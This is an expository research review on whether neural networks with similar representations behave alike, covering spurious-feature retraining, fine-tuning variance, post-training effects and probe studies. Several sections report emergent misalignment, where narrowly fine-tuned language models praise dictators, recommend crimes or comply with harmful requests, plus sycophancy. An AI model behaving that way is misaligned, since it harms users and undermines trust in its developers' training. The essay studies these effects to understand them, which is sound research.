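On CelebA, the original classifier scored 46.9% on its worst group, while every group scored at least 88.3% with the new readout. The two readouts therefore disagreed on at least 41% of that group's photographs, although both used the same activations. Average accuracy fell on all four datasets. Ordinary training did little to favor the new readout, because relying on the cue raises accuracy on data where the cue usually holds.

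Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird matched its background. The network's worst-group accuracy was only 38.4%, because it relied on the background even though it could recognise the birds. On pictures of birds against plain grey, it got 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start.

In a harder test, each image stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 above a more complicated picture, and both halves perfectly predicted the label during training. When the halves disagreed at test time, the networks relied entirely on the digit and scored 0% in the worst group. A linear classifier fitted to their activations could still read the lower half accurately when that half showed another digit or an item of clothing. It did much less well when the lower half was a colour photograph of a car or truck, so in that case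 the representation was also part of the problem.

### Where robust training makes its difference

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a better training method produces better features. It compared ordinary training with group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce its error on the group where the error is currently highest. On Waterbirds, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% and group DRO reached 90.6%. When the researchers refitted the last layer of both networks on balanced data, the ordinary network rose to 91.1% and the group DRO network stood at 90%.

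The results were similar on the other datasets, which included satellite images and two text tasks, with no robust method beating ordinary training by more than one or two percentage points after refitting. Refitting also failed to improve the best group DRO networks, which suggests that their last layers were already close to the best available. Group DRO helped mainly by changing how the last layer weighted features that ordinary training also learns.

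This evidence is closer to ordinary practice than the evidence from frozen networks, because two standard ways of training a whole network produced equally usable features but different decisions. However, refitting tests only what a linear classifier can extract, so it does not show that the two networks had the same geometry.

Izmailov and colleagues also trained 78 combinations of architecture and pretraining on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy rose almost linearly with ordinary accuracy after refitting, but the relationship was much looser before it. Many of the Waterbirds networks had scored about 20% in their worst group whatever their ordinary accuracy, and the CelebA network with the best worst-group score (51%) was not the most accurate overall. This bears on the argument that capable models will act alike, because better networks reliably had better information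 about the object but did not as reliably make better decisions after ordinary training.

Waterbirds is a weaker example than it looks, though, because most of the bird features came from general pretraining, and training on the skewed data did not destroy them. A ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group once Izmailov and colleagues fitted a last layer to the dataset, compared with 92.9% for one that had. With a larger network, the figures were 94% and 94.3%. On CelebA, the satellite images and a set of chest X-rays, training on the task did improve the features. On the X-rays, refitting the last layer rarely improved the classifier, possibly because it already weighted its features well.

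### When the last layer is not enough

A classifier's last layer can only use information that the earlier layers represent. When shape and texture conflict in a picture, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet (a large set of labelled photographs) classifies by shape only 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34% by retraining only the last layer on images with their normal texture removed. Training a whole network on those images raises it to 81.4%.

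Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, worked out one condition under which the needed feature is learned badly. They analysed a two-layer linear network whose input has a core part, which determines the answer, and a spurious part, which follows the answer only in the training data. Neither is perfectly reliable. Let $\eta_{core}^2$ be the variance of the noise between the core part and the label, and $\eta_{spu}^2$ the variance of the noise in the spurious part. Training error is lowest when the network puts a share

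$$\alpha = \frac{\eta_{spu}^2}{\eta_{core}^2 + \eta_{spu}^2}$$

of its weight on the core part and the rest on the spurious part. If the labels follow the core part exactly, $\alpha$ is 1. If the core noise has four times the variance of the spurious noise, $\alpha$ is 0.2. With a single hidden unit, a new last layer would then have to multiply the unit's activation by five to recover the whole core signal. That also multiplies the useless spurious part, so the best new layer is a compromise. Ye and colleagues proved that retraining comes close to the lowest possible error when core noise is much smaller than spurious noise, and can fall far short of it in the reverse case.

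Ye and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some of the birds in Waterbirds, a dataset where the background disagrees with the label in 5% of the training pictures. With no mislabelling, training on the task improved worst-group accuracy after refitting the classifier by 1.8 points over the pretrained network. With 10% mislabelled, training lowered it by 5.5 points. The refitted classifier still scored 87.6%, so the network had kept information about birds, but that information had become harder to use. Ye and colleagues recovered most of the loss, reaching 92.4%, by freezing some of the pretrained features before training the rest.

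More recent work also suggests that the last layer is not always the best one to fit a classifier to. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, fitted linear classifiers to every layer of publicly available image networks and compared them on data that differed from the training data. Classifiers on earlier layers often did better than those on the last. When they fitted the classifiers only on the original training data and used some shifted data to choose the layer, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 56% from the last layer and 82% from the best earlier layer. On Waterbirds it was 79.4% and 87.1%. But with plenty of shifted data for fitting, the last two candidate layers nearly tied on Waterbirds, at 93.9% and 94.0%, and in vision transformers the gain from using an earlier layer ranged from −0.2 to 1.3 points on three datasets.

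This weakens the 2022 title's claim that retraining the last layer is "sufficient", but strengthens the case that networks with similar representations can make different decisions. If the late layers discard usable information, networks that match at an earlier layer can differ more in their later layers than the last-layer experiments suggest.

### Training the same model again and again

All the refitting experiments are limited as evidence about AI systems because researchers changed the readout on purpose. They refit it on new data in which the cue no longer predicted the right answer, and it learned to fit those data. The experiments therefore don't show whether networks with similar features come to decide differently when nobody is trying to make them do so.

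In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT (trained it further on a specific task) 100 times on the MultiNLI data. The runs all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random initial weights of the small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples.

On ordinary test sentences, the 100 models all had accuracies between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentence pairs designed to detect reliance on shared words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", though the words are the same. On pairs like this one, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points. On related pairs, where a phrase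 such as "behind the manager" separates subject from verb, it ranged from 4% to 76%.

Some of the spread in test scores between training runs comes from which examples happen to be in the test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) measured how much by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of test error was 0.80 points, but the paper estimated that only 0.21 would remain on an unlimited test. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation came from differences between the trained models. The choice of test examples cannot account for the spread that McCoy and colleagues found, since even a test of only 100 sentence pairs would add a standard deviation of at most 5 points.

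D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argued that this is a general problem. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic in which each infected person infects $\beta$ others a day and stays infectious for $D$ days. Early on, cases grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, and only that rate can be estimated from the early data. The values $\beta = 0.3$, $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$, $D = 2$ both give growth of 0.2 a day, but at the peak 30% of the population is infected in the first case and under 5% in the second.

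In one of the same paper's many such tests on real networks, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained image network 30 times on ImageNet. Accuracy on ordinary test images was 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points. On images with badly distorted contrast, the standard deviation was 1.9 points. Any two of the models disagreed on 6.4% of ordinary images and on 25.3% of ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show familiar objects in unusual settings. Part of that increase occurred because ObjectNet is harder, and the models got only 52% of its images right. But their accuracy on ObjectNet also varied more than randomly scattered errors would produce, which was not true of their accuracy on ordinary images.

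D'Amour and colleagues also trained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times. In one task, the models scored how similar two sentences are. All 100 did about equally well, with scores that correlated at 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The team then measured how much closer the models rated "a woman is walking" than "a man is walking" to sentences about particular professions. The correlation between this gap and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models. A model's performance on the ordinary test gave little indication of how strongly it relied on gender. The differences came from both pretraining and fine-tuning. The team also reproduced the sentence-pair result and found that it, too, was sensitive to the random seed used in pretraining.

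### How far the repeated runs answer the objection

The repeated runs show that models can diverge by chance in ways an ordinary test does not detect. The 100 models started from the same BERT weights, but fine-tuning changed those weights along with the classifier on top, so the runs do not show that models with a fixed representation can diverge this way.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for the layers where the 100 models had diverged. They took the ten best and ten worst models on the shared-word sentences and stitched them together in pairs, joining the early layers of one to the later layers of another without the usual trained map. Joins in roughly the first three quarters of the network barely reduced accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI sentences. Later joins reduced it considerably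 when they combined a good model with a bad one, but barely when both models came from the same group. CKA, a measure of similarity between representations, also distinguished the two groups only in the late layers.

The models still shared most of their early computation and diverged near the end. If we divide the network halfway and treat the later layers as the readout, the models are a fair example of nearly the same representation with different readouts, and nobody designed the difference. If we divide it just before the last layer, the representations themselves differ. CKA detected this difference using only ordinary sentences, on which all the models scored about the same, so comparing representations revealed something about behaviour that the usual test missed. However, it worked in the late layers, and Brown and colleagues already knew which models belonged to which group. They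 did not try to sort the models by CKA alone.

There is a mathematical reason to expect chance to affect decisions through the layers before the last one. Fitting a last layer to fixed activations is a logistic regression. With the usual penalty on the squares of the weights, it has exactly one best solution, which training reaches from any random start if it runs to completion. Two networks with identical activations before the last layer will therefore end up with the same last layer unless their training data or settings differ. There is no such guarantee when several layers remain to be trained. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can then reach many equally good solutions, and that small random differences determine which one it reaches.

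Performance was also reasonably consistent across runs in five of the six main categories of trick sentence that McCoy and colleagues tested. On passive sentences, where "the senators were helped by the managers" does not imply "the senators helped the managers", all 100 models had accuracies between 0% and 4%. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish failures like those on Waterbirds, where the training data favour the wrong cue and identically trained models should make similar mistakes, from underspecified ones, where the training data don't determine the choice and the models differ. A shared starting point and shared data can make even a model's mistakes predictable, but one copy's behaviour is a poor guide to another's when the training data leave the choice open.

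## Language models from one starting point with different dispositions

Developers routinely post-train a base model into an assistant, which other people then fine-tune for their own purposes. Every version inherits the same knowledge of grammar, geography and medicine, but one may refuse a request that another carries out.

Language models that share a starting point are a favourable test for the view that models with similar representations will act alike. A fine-tuned model begins with its parent's weights, so the two start with identical representations and differ only as far as the new training changes them. The entries in their activation vectors also correspond one to one, at least at first, so researchers can compare directions using cosine similarity. If similar representations brought similar dispositions, it should be easy to predict one model's behaviour from a relative's. These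 models can show that similar representations permit different dispositions. But because they inherit their resemblance, they are no evidence that models with separate origins converge on similar representations.

Base models and their post-trained versions differ when they have to choose. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 such pairs on 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model read a game's rules and its history up to the moment of choice. The researchers correlated the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, such as "accept" and "reject", with what the people did. The base model's correlation was higher in 213 of 235 comparisons. In one-shot games, which have no history, the post-trained model was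 the better predictor about four times as often as the base model, and its predictions were closer to the game-theoretic equilibrium.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training pulls models towards how people ought to behave and away from how they actually behave. Prompt format doesn't explain the gap, because base models still won about five to one whether both versions received the same plain text or both received the chat format. The 235 comparisons are not independent, though, because a pair can count once for each kind of game, and 97 comparisons come from the Qwen family. The study measured only outputs, so it doesn't show how much the models in each pair differed internally.

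### What post-training changes inside a model

Some of what a base model represents survives post-training almost intact. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) found that factual knowledge stayed in the same locations. The base and post-trained models also had similar directions in their activations for truthfulness, similar enough that the base model's direction could steer the post-trained model. The direction for refusal changed, and the base model's refusal direction had only a limited effect on the post-trained model. This fits the idea that models can share knowledge and differ in disposition, but the difference in disposition appeared in the activations, so it did not come from the readout alone.

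Fine-tuning tends to change representations most in the later layers, as it did in the repeatedly fine-tuned copies of BERT. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) used CKA to compare each layer of four models before and after fine-tuning, and similarity fell most in the later layers for every model and task. But the models were fine-tuned on tasks such as translation and question answering, and a model can learn to translate without changing which requests it refuses.

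How similar two models' representations appear also depends on the text used to compare them. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compared the directions along which base and post-trained models encode eight quantities, including the entropy of the incoming token. On text that the post-trained model had not written, the average cosine with the base model's directions was between 0.33 and 0.74 for seven of the quantities and 0.07 for the eighth. On text that the post-trained model had generated itself, the cosine was negative for all eight, between −0.06 and −0.38. Negative cosines rule out shared directions, but the models could still share a geometry, because rotation preserves geometry. Still, the result is a reason for caution in applying the convergence studies to a model working through a long task, since those studies used pictures and captions from elsewhere and such a model mostly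 reads its own earlier output.

Researchers can also compare two models concept by concept with a crosscoder, a network trained on both models' activations at once. The crosscoder breaks the activations into features, each with one direction in the base model and one in the chat model. Researchers count a feature as new in the chat model if its direction has zero length in the base model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) points out that the base model may encode the same concept through a different combination of features, and that the crosscoder's training objective treats the two descriptions as equally good. The crosscoder can therefore label a shared concept as chat-only, which exaggerates how much post-training added.

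#### Three ways to change a behaviour

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, offer a way to separate changes in representation from changes in readout. They approximate the probability that a model shows some behaviour on input $x$ as

$$p(\text{behaviour} \mid x) \approx \sigma\big(\beta^\top [\,z(x) + \tau\,]\big), \qquad z(x) = U^\top \phi(x),$$

where $\phi(x)$ holds the standardised activations and $U$ picks out the few directions that matter for the behaviour. The vector $z(x)$ is the input's position along those directions, $\beta$ holds the readout's weights, $\tau$ sets a threshold, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training can move the directions $U$, shift the positions $z(x)$, or change $\beta$ and $\tau$. Suppose there is one direction, with $\beta = 2$ and an input at $z = 1$. With $\tau = -2$ the model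 shows the behaviour 12% of the time, and with $\tau = 0$ it does so 88% of the time, though its representation of the input is the same.

Wang and colleagues tracked repetitive text and sycophancy, which is agreeing with whatever the user believes, through controlled post-training. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, substantially altered the internal directions linked to these behaviours. Reward-based training, which makes high-scoring answers more likely, changed the behaviour but largely preserved the directions. They call the second result reweighting, but the term covers both a shift in positions along the directions and a change in the readout. Only a change in the readout is a case of the same representation leading to a different action.

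Few studies measure both overall geometry and behaviour in the same models. Kabir and Tiganj (2026) did so in *Behind Harmful Compliance* and found that models equally willing to comply with harmful requests could differ greatly internally. Some stayed close to the original safe model's geometry and still recognised harm, while others drifted far from it.

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) provides similar evidence from probes, comparing Llama-3-8B with two variants trained to be safer. At every layer, the researchers fitted probes to the activations at the last token of 300 harmful requests and 300 ordinary instructions, before the model had begun to answer. The probes could easily tell the two kinds of prompt apart in all three models, even though the models differed in how safely they responded. However, the harmful and ordinary prompts came from separate collections, so a probe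 could succeed by detecting topic or phrasing. This makes the comparison a lenient test of whether the models represent harm in the same way.

A disposition can also stay the same while the representations change. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) tracked the shape of the cloud of activations during fine-tuning. In TinyLlama, Gemma and Mistral, the representations reorganised substantially, but the models still refused only 2–3% of harmful prompts, which is the measurement's noise floor. In Phi-3, which had already learned to follow instructions, refusals rose to between 8% and 40%, depending on the training objective. Refusal rate is a coarse measure, and next-token probabilities did shift in the first three models.

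### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour from narrow training to unrelated subjects emergent misalignment. The model gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on a wider set of 48 that the researchers had chosen in advance. When they presented the same vulnerable code in training as material for a security course, the broad misalignment mostly disappeared, so the content of the code alone can't explain it.

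Later in 2025, Soligo and colleagues looked for a common cause inside models that had become misaligned through fine-tuning on different datasets. For each one, they took the average difference in activations between the misaligned model and its original. The cosine similarity between these directions was above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one model's direction at every layer cut its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from two models fine-tuned on other data reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%.

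Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that every model Soligo and colleagues compared was a fine-tune of one released checkpoint. The result therefore shows convergence among "a set of updates to a common starting point", not separate models arriving at one representation of bad character. Soligo and colleagues also built their directions from models that were already misaligned, so they could not test directly whether the structure existed before the models became misaligned.

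#### A subspace that predates the training

Nadaf looked for the structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter model that had not yet been made misaligned. Nadaf ran the same response through the model twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Since the words of the response were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. For each of four domains (medicine, finance, extreme sports and code), Nadaf averaged this difference over the response, repeated the process for many pairs of prompts, and kept the four directions that captured most of the variation. These directions formed a small "persona subspace" for that domain.

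The four persona subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513, on a scale where 1 means identical. Random subspaces would overlap by 0.0008, but exceeding that shows little, because subspaces for writing style overlapped even more across domains, at 0.801. A more informative result is that the part the persona subspaces shared lay mostly outside the part the style subspaces shared, with an overlap of 0.182.

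Nadaf then held the subspace fixed and changed the model's activations along it, either while fine-tuning the model on bad advice or while running the original model. Another language model judged the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent and scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

| Model | Change to its activations | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | None | 27.7% |
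| Fine-tuned on bad advice | Persona subspace removed throughout training | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | Random subspace of the same size removed throughout training | 27.5% |
| Original | None | 0.0% |
| Original | Persona subspace added, at the highest dose within the preset range | 45.4% |
| Original | Random vector of the same length added | None |

The original model already had the persona subspace but gave no misaligned answers. It could represent a reckless speaker, as any model must to write a convincing villain, but it did not speak as one by default until it was trained on bad advice. Having the subspace therefore didn't determine the model's disposition, which depended on how strongly its activations moved along that subspace.

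One reason to read the table cautiously is that removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, and its score for giving the trained kind of bad advice fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf could not tell whether the intervention had removed a source of misalignment or the capacity to represent a character. The random subspace matched the persona subspace in size but not in how much of the model's activity it captured, so a control matched on both might have disrupted the model more. And when Nadaf removed the subspace from a model that had already finished its bad training, only 36% of the misalignment went away, so the rest may come from elsewhere in the model.

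It is also unclear whether the subspace came from pretraining or post-training, because Nadaf extracted it from a model that had already been through both. Related work by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, which Nadaf discusses, found persona directions early in pretraining that could still steer the finished model, though their cosine similarity with the final directions was only about 0.3.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared the behaviour and internal features of four open-weight models before and after misalignment training. They identified the features with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many features of which only a few are active at once. Most of the relevant features were present in each model both before and after training, but training on bad data strengthened those related to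 deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak personas, and weakened those related to safety and to the assistant's identity. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models back to nearly their original rates.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether the similarity extends from representations to the parts that compute them. They fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. They then ranked 368 attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) by how far each pushed the original model towards misalignment. The same three heads ranked in the top five for all three fine-tuned models. When Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with the original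 model's, misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. Replacing the outputs of random heads from the same layers had little effect. The test used only nine prompts. The three models were again fine-tuned from the same original, so it makes sense to ask whether a given head does the same job in each.

### How robust the effect is

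Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested whether a model could switch back and forth between misaligned and aligned behavior. They took the same Qwen model that Nadaf used and fine-tuned it on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on risky advice again. At first, the safe training seemed to correct the model quickly and lastingly. Forty safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back.

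Rao and colleagues then noticed that their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. They conclude that both misalignment and recovery depend heavily on surface properties of the data. They also looked for an internal signal of the change by tracking sudden turns in the direction of the weights being trained. They found one in the first phase, but it did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers and did not recur in later phases.

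Nadaf replies that the mismatch in length was in the safe answers that Rao and colleagues had generated themselves, so it does not undermine the original demonstrations. That seems right, but the broader worry about robustness remains, and some of the evidence for it is Nadaf's own. When Nadaf fine-tuned the model on insecure code, judges rated between 1.8% and 5.2% of its answers as misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the version framed as educational. The contrast that made emergent misalignment famous was therefore missing, or even reversed. Nadaf also cites Schreiber and Goldstein, who report that the effect largely fails to reproduce across open-weight models. Vetter and colleagues found that format matters as well, since misaligned documents written by people did not reliably cause the effect but question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did.

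The measured rate also depends on the questions. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises work by Dubiński and colleagues, who found that several common remedies, such as diluting the bad data or adding harmless training afterwards, hide the misalignment on general tests but do not remove it on prompts that resemble the training data. Two fine-tuned models can therefore look equally safe on a standard set of questions and still have different dispositions.

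The brittleness is evidence against any simple link between representation and action. If answer length can determine whether a model recovers, knowing that the model contains a persona subspace isn't enough to predict how it will behave after a given round of training.

### Which values move together

Emergent misalignment is an extreme case of how training a model to have one trait changes others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues measured this effect in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (October 2026) for 66 values from the constitution Anthropic wrote to describe how its Claude models should behave. They used four base models, two from the Olmo family and two from Qwen. For each of 49 values, they trained a separate copy of every base model to favour that value, once with pairs of better and worse answers and once with example answers. They then scored every copy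 on all 66 values, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values call for different actions.

The score for how training on value $v_1$ affects value $v_2$ is

$$G(v_1, v_2) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

where $a$ and $a'$ measure how far the model's actions followed $v_2$ before and after training, from 0 to 1. If a model scored 0.4 on honesty before it was trained on some other value and 0.55 afterwards, training closed a quarter of the remaining gap and $G$ is 0.25. If honesty fell from 0.4 to 0.3, $G$ is −0.25.

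Liu and colleagues aimed to predict the whole table of effects before doing any of the training. For each value, they had the model read answers that supported it and answers that opposed it, and used the average difference in activations as the value's vector. The more similar two values' vectors were, the more training on one tended to raise the other. The best methods based on activations reached a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects. Comparing written descriptions of the values gave 0.05, so values with similar descriptions do not necessarily change together in a model.

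A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in rank order. Any method based on the similarity between two vectors could reach a correlation of at most 0.89, because it predicts the same effect in both directions, and the actual effects of training differ by direction. For example, Nadaf found that training on bad financial advice shifted the model towards misaligned answers to medical questions by 51 units of log-probability, while training on bad medical advice shifted it towards misaligned answers to financial questions by only 11.

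The geometry of values also helped to predict how firmly a model keeps to its training. Liu and colleagues trained one model on 64 different sets of six values, then tested whether it stuck to them after they inserted a reply that went against them. Models trained on sets whose vectors were more similar tended to stick to their values better, with a rank correlation of 0.43.

#### A value space that models may share

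Liu and colleagues then compared the models with one another. For each of the eight combinations of base model and training method, they made a 66 × 66 table of the similarities between value vectors, like the tables CKA compares but with values in place of inputs. The tables had an average rank correlation of 0.84, and the figure for Olmo-3-7B and Qwen-3-8B in the answer-pair setting was 0.90. Unlike the evidence from emergent misalignment, this evidence comes from models with different developers and separate pretraining. Liu and colleagues reasonably call it initial evidence, since the two families probably learned from overlapping text and all the models in the answer-pair setting first had the same neutral fine-tuning. A rank correlation also compares only the order of the similarities, so, like the earlier findings on convergence, this result is stronger evidence that the models agree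 about which things are close together than that they agree about distances.

A simple linear model shows what such a shared geometry would and wouldn't determine. Let $v_i$ be a vector of length 1 for value $i$, and suppose that training on value $i$ shifts the model's activations by $c\,v_i$. If the strength of value $j$ depends on the activations along $v_j$, it changes by

$$c\,(v_i \cdot v_j) = c \cos\theta_{ij}.$$

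Suppose the cosine between the honesty and candour vectors is 0.6, and between honesty and deference it is −0.3. Training that raises honesty by 1 then raises candour by 0.6 and lowers deference by 0.3, and training that lowers honesty by 1 does the reverse. The model's geometry determines the cosines, but the training data determine which value is trained and the sign of $c$. In the linear model, the two resulting models differ in all three dispositions, although the angles between their value vectors are the same.

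The experiments roughly fit this picture. Training on insecure code and training on bad medical advice both moved models in the same direction, and Rao and colleagues could move one model back and forth by switching between risky and safe advice. But real training also changes the geometry, as Wang and colleagues found for supervised fine-tuning, and the modest correlation of 0.45 shows that the linear model leaves out a lot. Even so, someone who knew that two models shared a map of values could reasonably expect candour to rise and fall with honesty in both. To find out whether either model is honest, they would need to test it or know how its developers had trained it.

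## Information that a model holds but does not act on

Studies of a single model also provide evidence on whether models with similar representations will act alike. Researchers can decode what one model's activations contain just before it acts, then check whether the action is consistent with that information. If the information does not determine the action, a second model could hold the same information and act differently. But the two models could also fail to use the information in the same way, and so still act alike.

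A probe can decode information that the model does not use. Information counts as used only if changing it changes what the model does. Suppose the activations at some layer contain one number for how harmful a request is and another for how polite it is, both between 0 and 1, and the readout computes a refusal score as a weighted sum of the two. If the weight on harm is 0, changing the harm number never changes the score, even though a probe can read it perfectly. If the weights are 0.1 on harm and −3 on politeness, the readout does use harm, but a little politeness outweighs it. Either model might comply with a request that a probe correctly labels harmful. The probe may also have computed harmfulness itself from cruder information, such as the words in the request. An accurate probe alongside a wrong action does not show which of these happened.

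### A probe and an output on different scales

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 short patient cases to Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and asked whether each contained a clinical hazard and what to do about it. Physicians had judged 144 of the cases hazardous, and the model flagged 65 of these (45.1%). The researchers also trained linear probes on the model's activations to separate hazardous cases from harmless ones. The best probe, at layer 23, reached an AUROC of 98.2%. They subtracted the first percentage from the second and reported a 53-point gap "between internal knowledge and output behaviour".

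Subtracting the 45.1% from the AUROC compares two different kinds of measure. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen hazard scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so it measures ranking and does not depend on a threshold. The 45.1% is the share of hazards flagged at one threshold. A model could rank every hazard above every harmless case, for an AUROC of 100%, and still flag only 65 of the 144 hazards because its threshold was high. The study's tables allow a fairer comparison of accuracy. The probe classified 96% of the 400 cases correctly and the model's answers were right on 70%, a gap of 26 points.

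Even that gap is probably overstated. The researchers' software counted a hazard as flagged if the answer contained a phrase such as "call your doctor". In the prompt, a care coordinator was passing on the patient's message, so the model often referred to the patient in the third person, and the software missed those recommendations. A better parser raised the measured share of hazards flagged to 72.9%. The probe had also learned from labelled examples what the physicians counted as a hazard, including privacy concerns and problems with keeping to a prescription, while the model had only a short prompt.

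The probe may also have detected differences in authorship or wording rather than danger. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that could tell only whether a physician had written the case would reach an AUROC of about 83%. The probe reached 96% even at the lowest layer, where activations hold little more than the words. The model did miss 39 hazards under the better parser, so there is probably some gap between what it represents and what it does, but we can't determine the size of that gap from this study.

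Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the missed hazards by changing activations while the model was running. They subtracted the average activation on missed hazards from the average on caught ones and added the resulting direction at layer 23. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards but made 4 of 65 correct answers wrong. They did not have time to test a random direction at that strength. At a tenth of the strength, the edit corrected 5 answers and made 5 wrong, no better than a random direction. A similar edit at layer 22 worked best at its highest strength, correcting 16 answers and making 5 wrong.

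The other two attempts were less successful. Fixing the values of 20 hazard-related features from a sparse autoencoder changed no answers, but neither did fixing random features, so the edit may have been too weak to test anything. The last attempt used Steerling-8B, a different model that passes its computation through 33,732 labelled medical concepts. The best setting of the hazard concepts corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but made 25 of 47 correct answers wrong, which was no better than changing random concepts.

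A very accurate probe did not give the researchers a reliable way to change the model's action. These results don't show that the model's representation of hazards has no effect on its actions, because the direction that best detects a concept is often not the one that best steers it.

### Splitting a bad choice into two losses

To compare a probe's output directly with an action, researchers need to work out which action the decoded information supports. Okcu, Wang and colleagues did this for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026). The model had to cross a 9 × 9 grid drawn in text, picking up a key and unlocking a door on the way to a goal. At each step it was given the whole grid and told whether it held the key, then wrote out its reasoning and chose to move left, right, up or down. The researchers recorded 200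 runs containing 3,194 decisions. For comparison, they also made the model choose a move at each step before writing any reasoning.

Probes on the activations estimated the model's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. Combining the three estimates gave a probability $q(s)$ for every possible state $s$, which Okcu and colleagues call the model's belief. They inferred the model's values from its choices by inverse reinforcement learning, a method that works backwards from behaviour to the preferences that would best explain it. Each state gets a value $g(s)$, computed from activations, and the method assumes that the model is more likely to make moves that lead to higher-valued states:

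$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp g(T(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp g(T(s,a'))},$$

where $T(s,a)$ is the state that move $a$ leads to from $s$. Let $\bar g(a')$ be the average value of move $a'$ over the belief $q$. If the model makes move $a$, its expected loss $\Delta$ splits into two parts:

$$\Delta = \underbrace{\max_{a'} \bar g(a') - \bar g(a)}_{R} \; + \; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\Big[\max_{a'} g(T(s,a'))\Big] - \max_{a'} \bar g(a')}_{I}$$

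The first part, $R$, is the belief-action gap, the value the model loses by not making the best move given its belief. The second, $I$, is the value of better information, the further amount it would gain by learning the true state before choosing. In one constructed example, the belief is spread over nine squares. The model moves right, which is worth 2.47 on average, although moving up would be worth 3.95. Choosing with full knowledge of the state would be worth 5.34. So $R$ is 1.48, $I$ is 1.39 and the total loss is 2.87.

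| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap, $R$ | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of better information, $I$ | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected loss, $\Delta$ | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief (higher means more spread out) | 1.494 | 2.085 |
| Exact position decoded, in states new to the probe | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Moves predicted by the value model, in states new to it | 29.2% | 45.2% |

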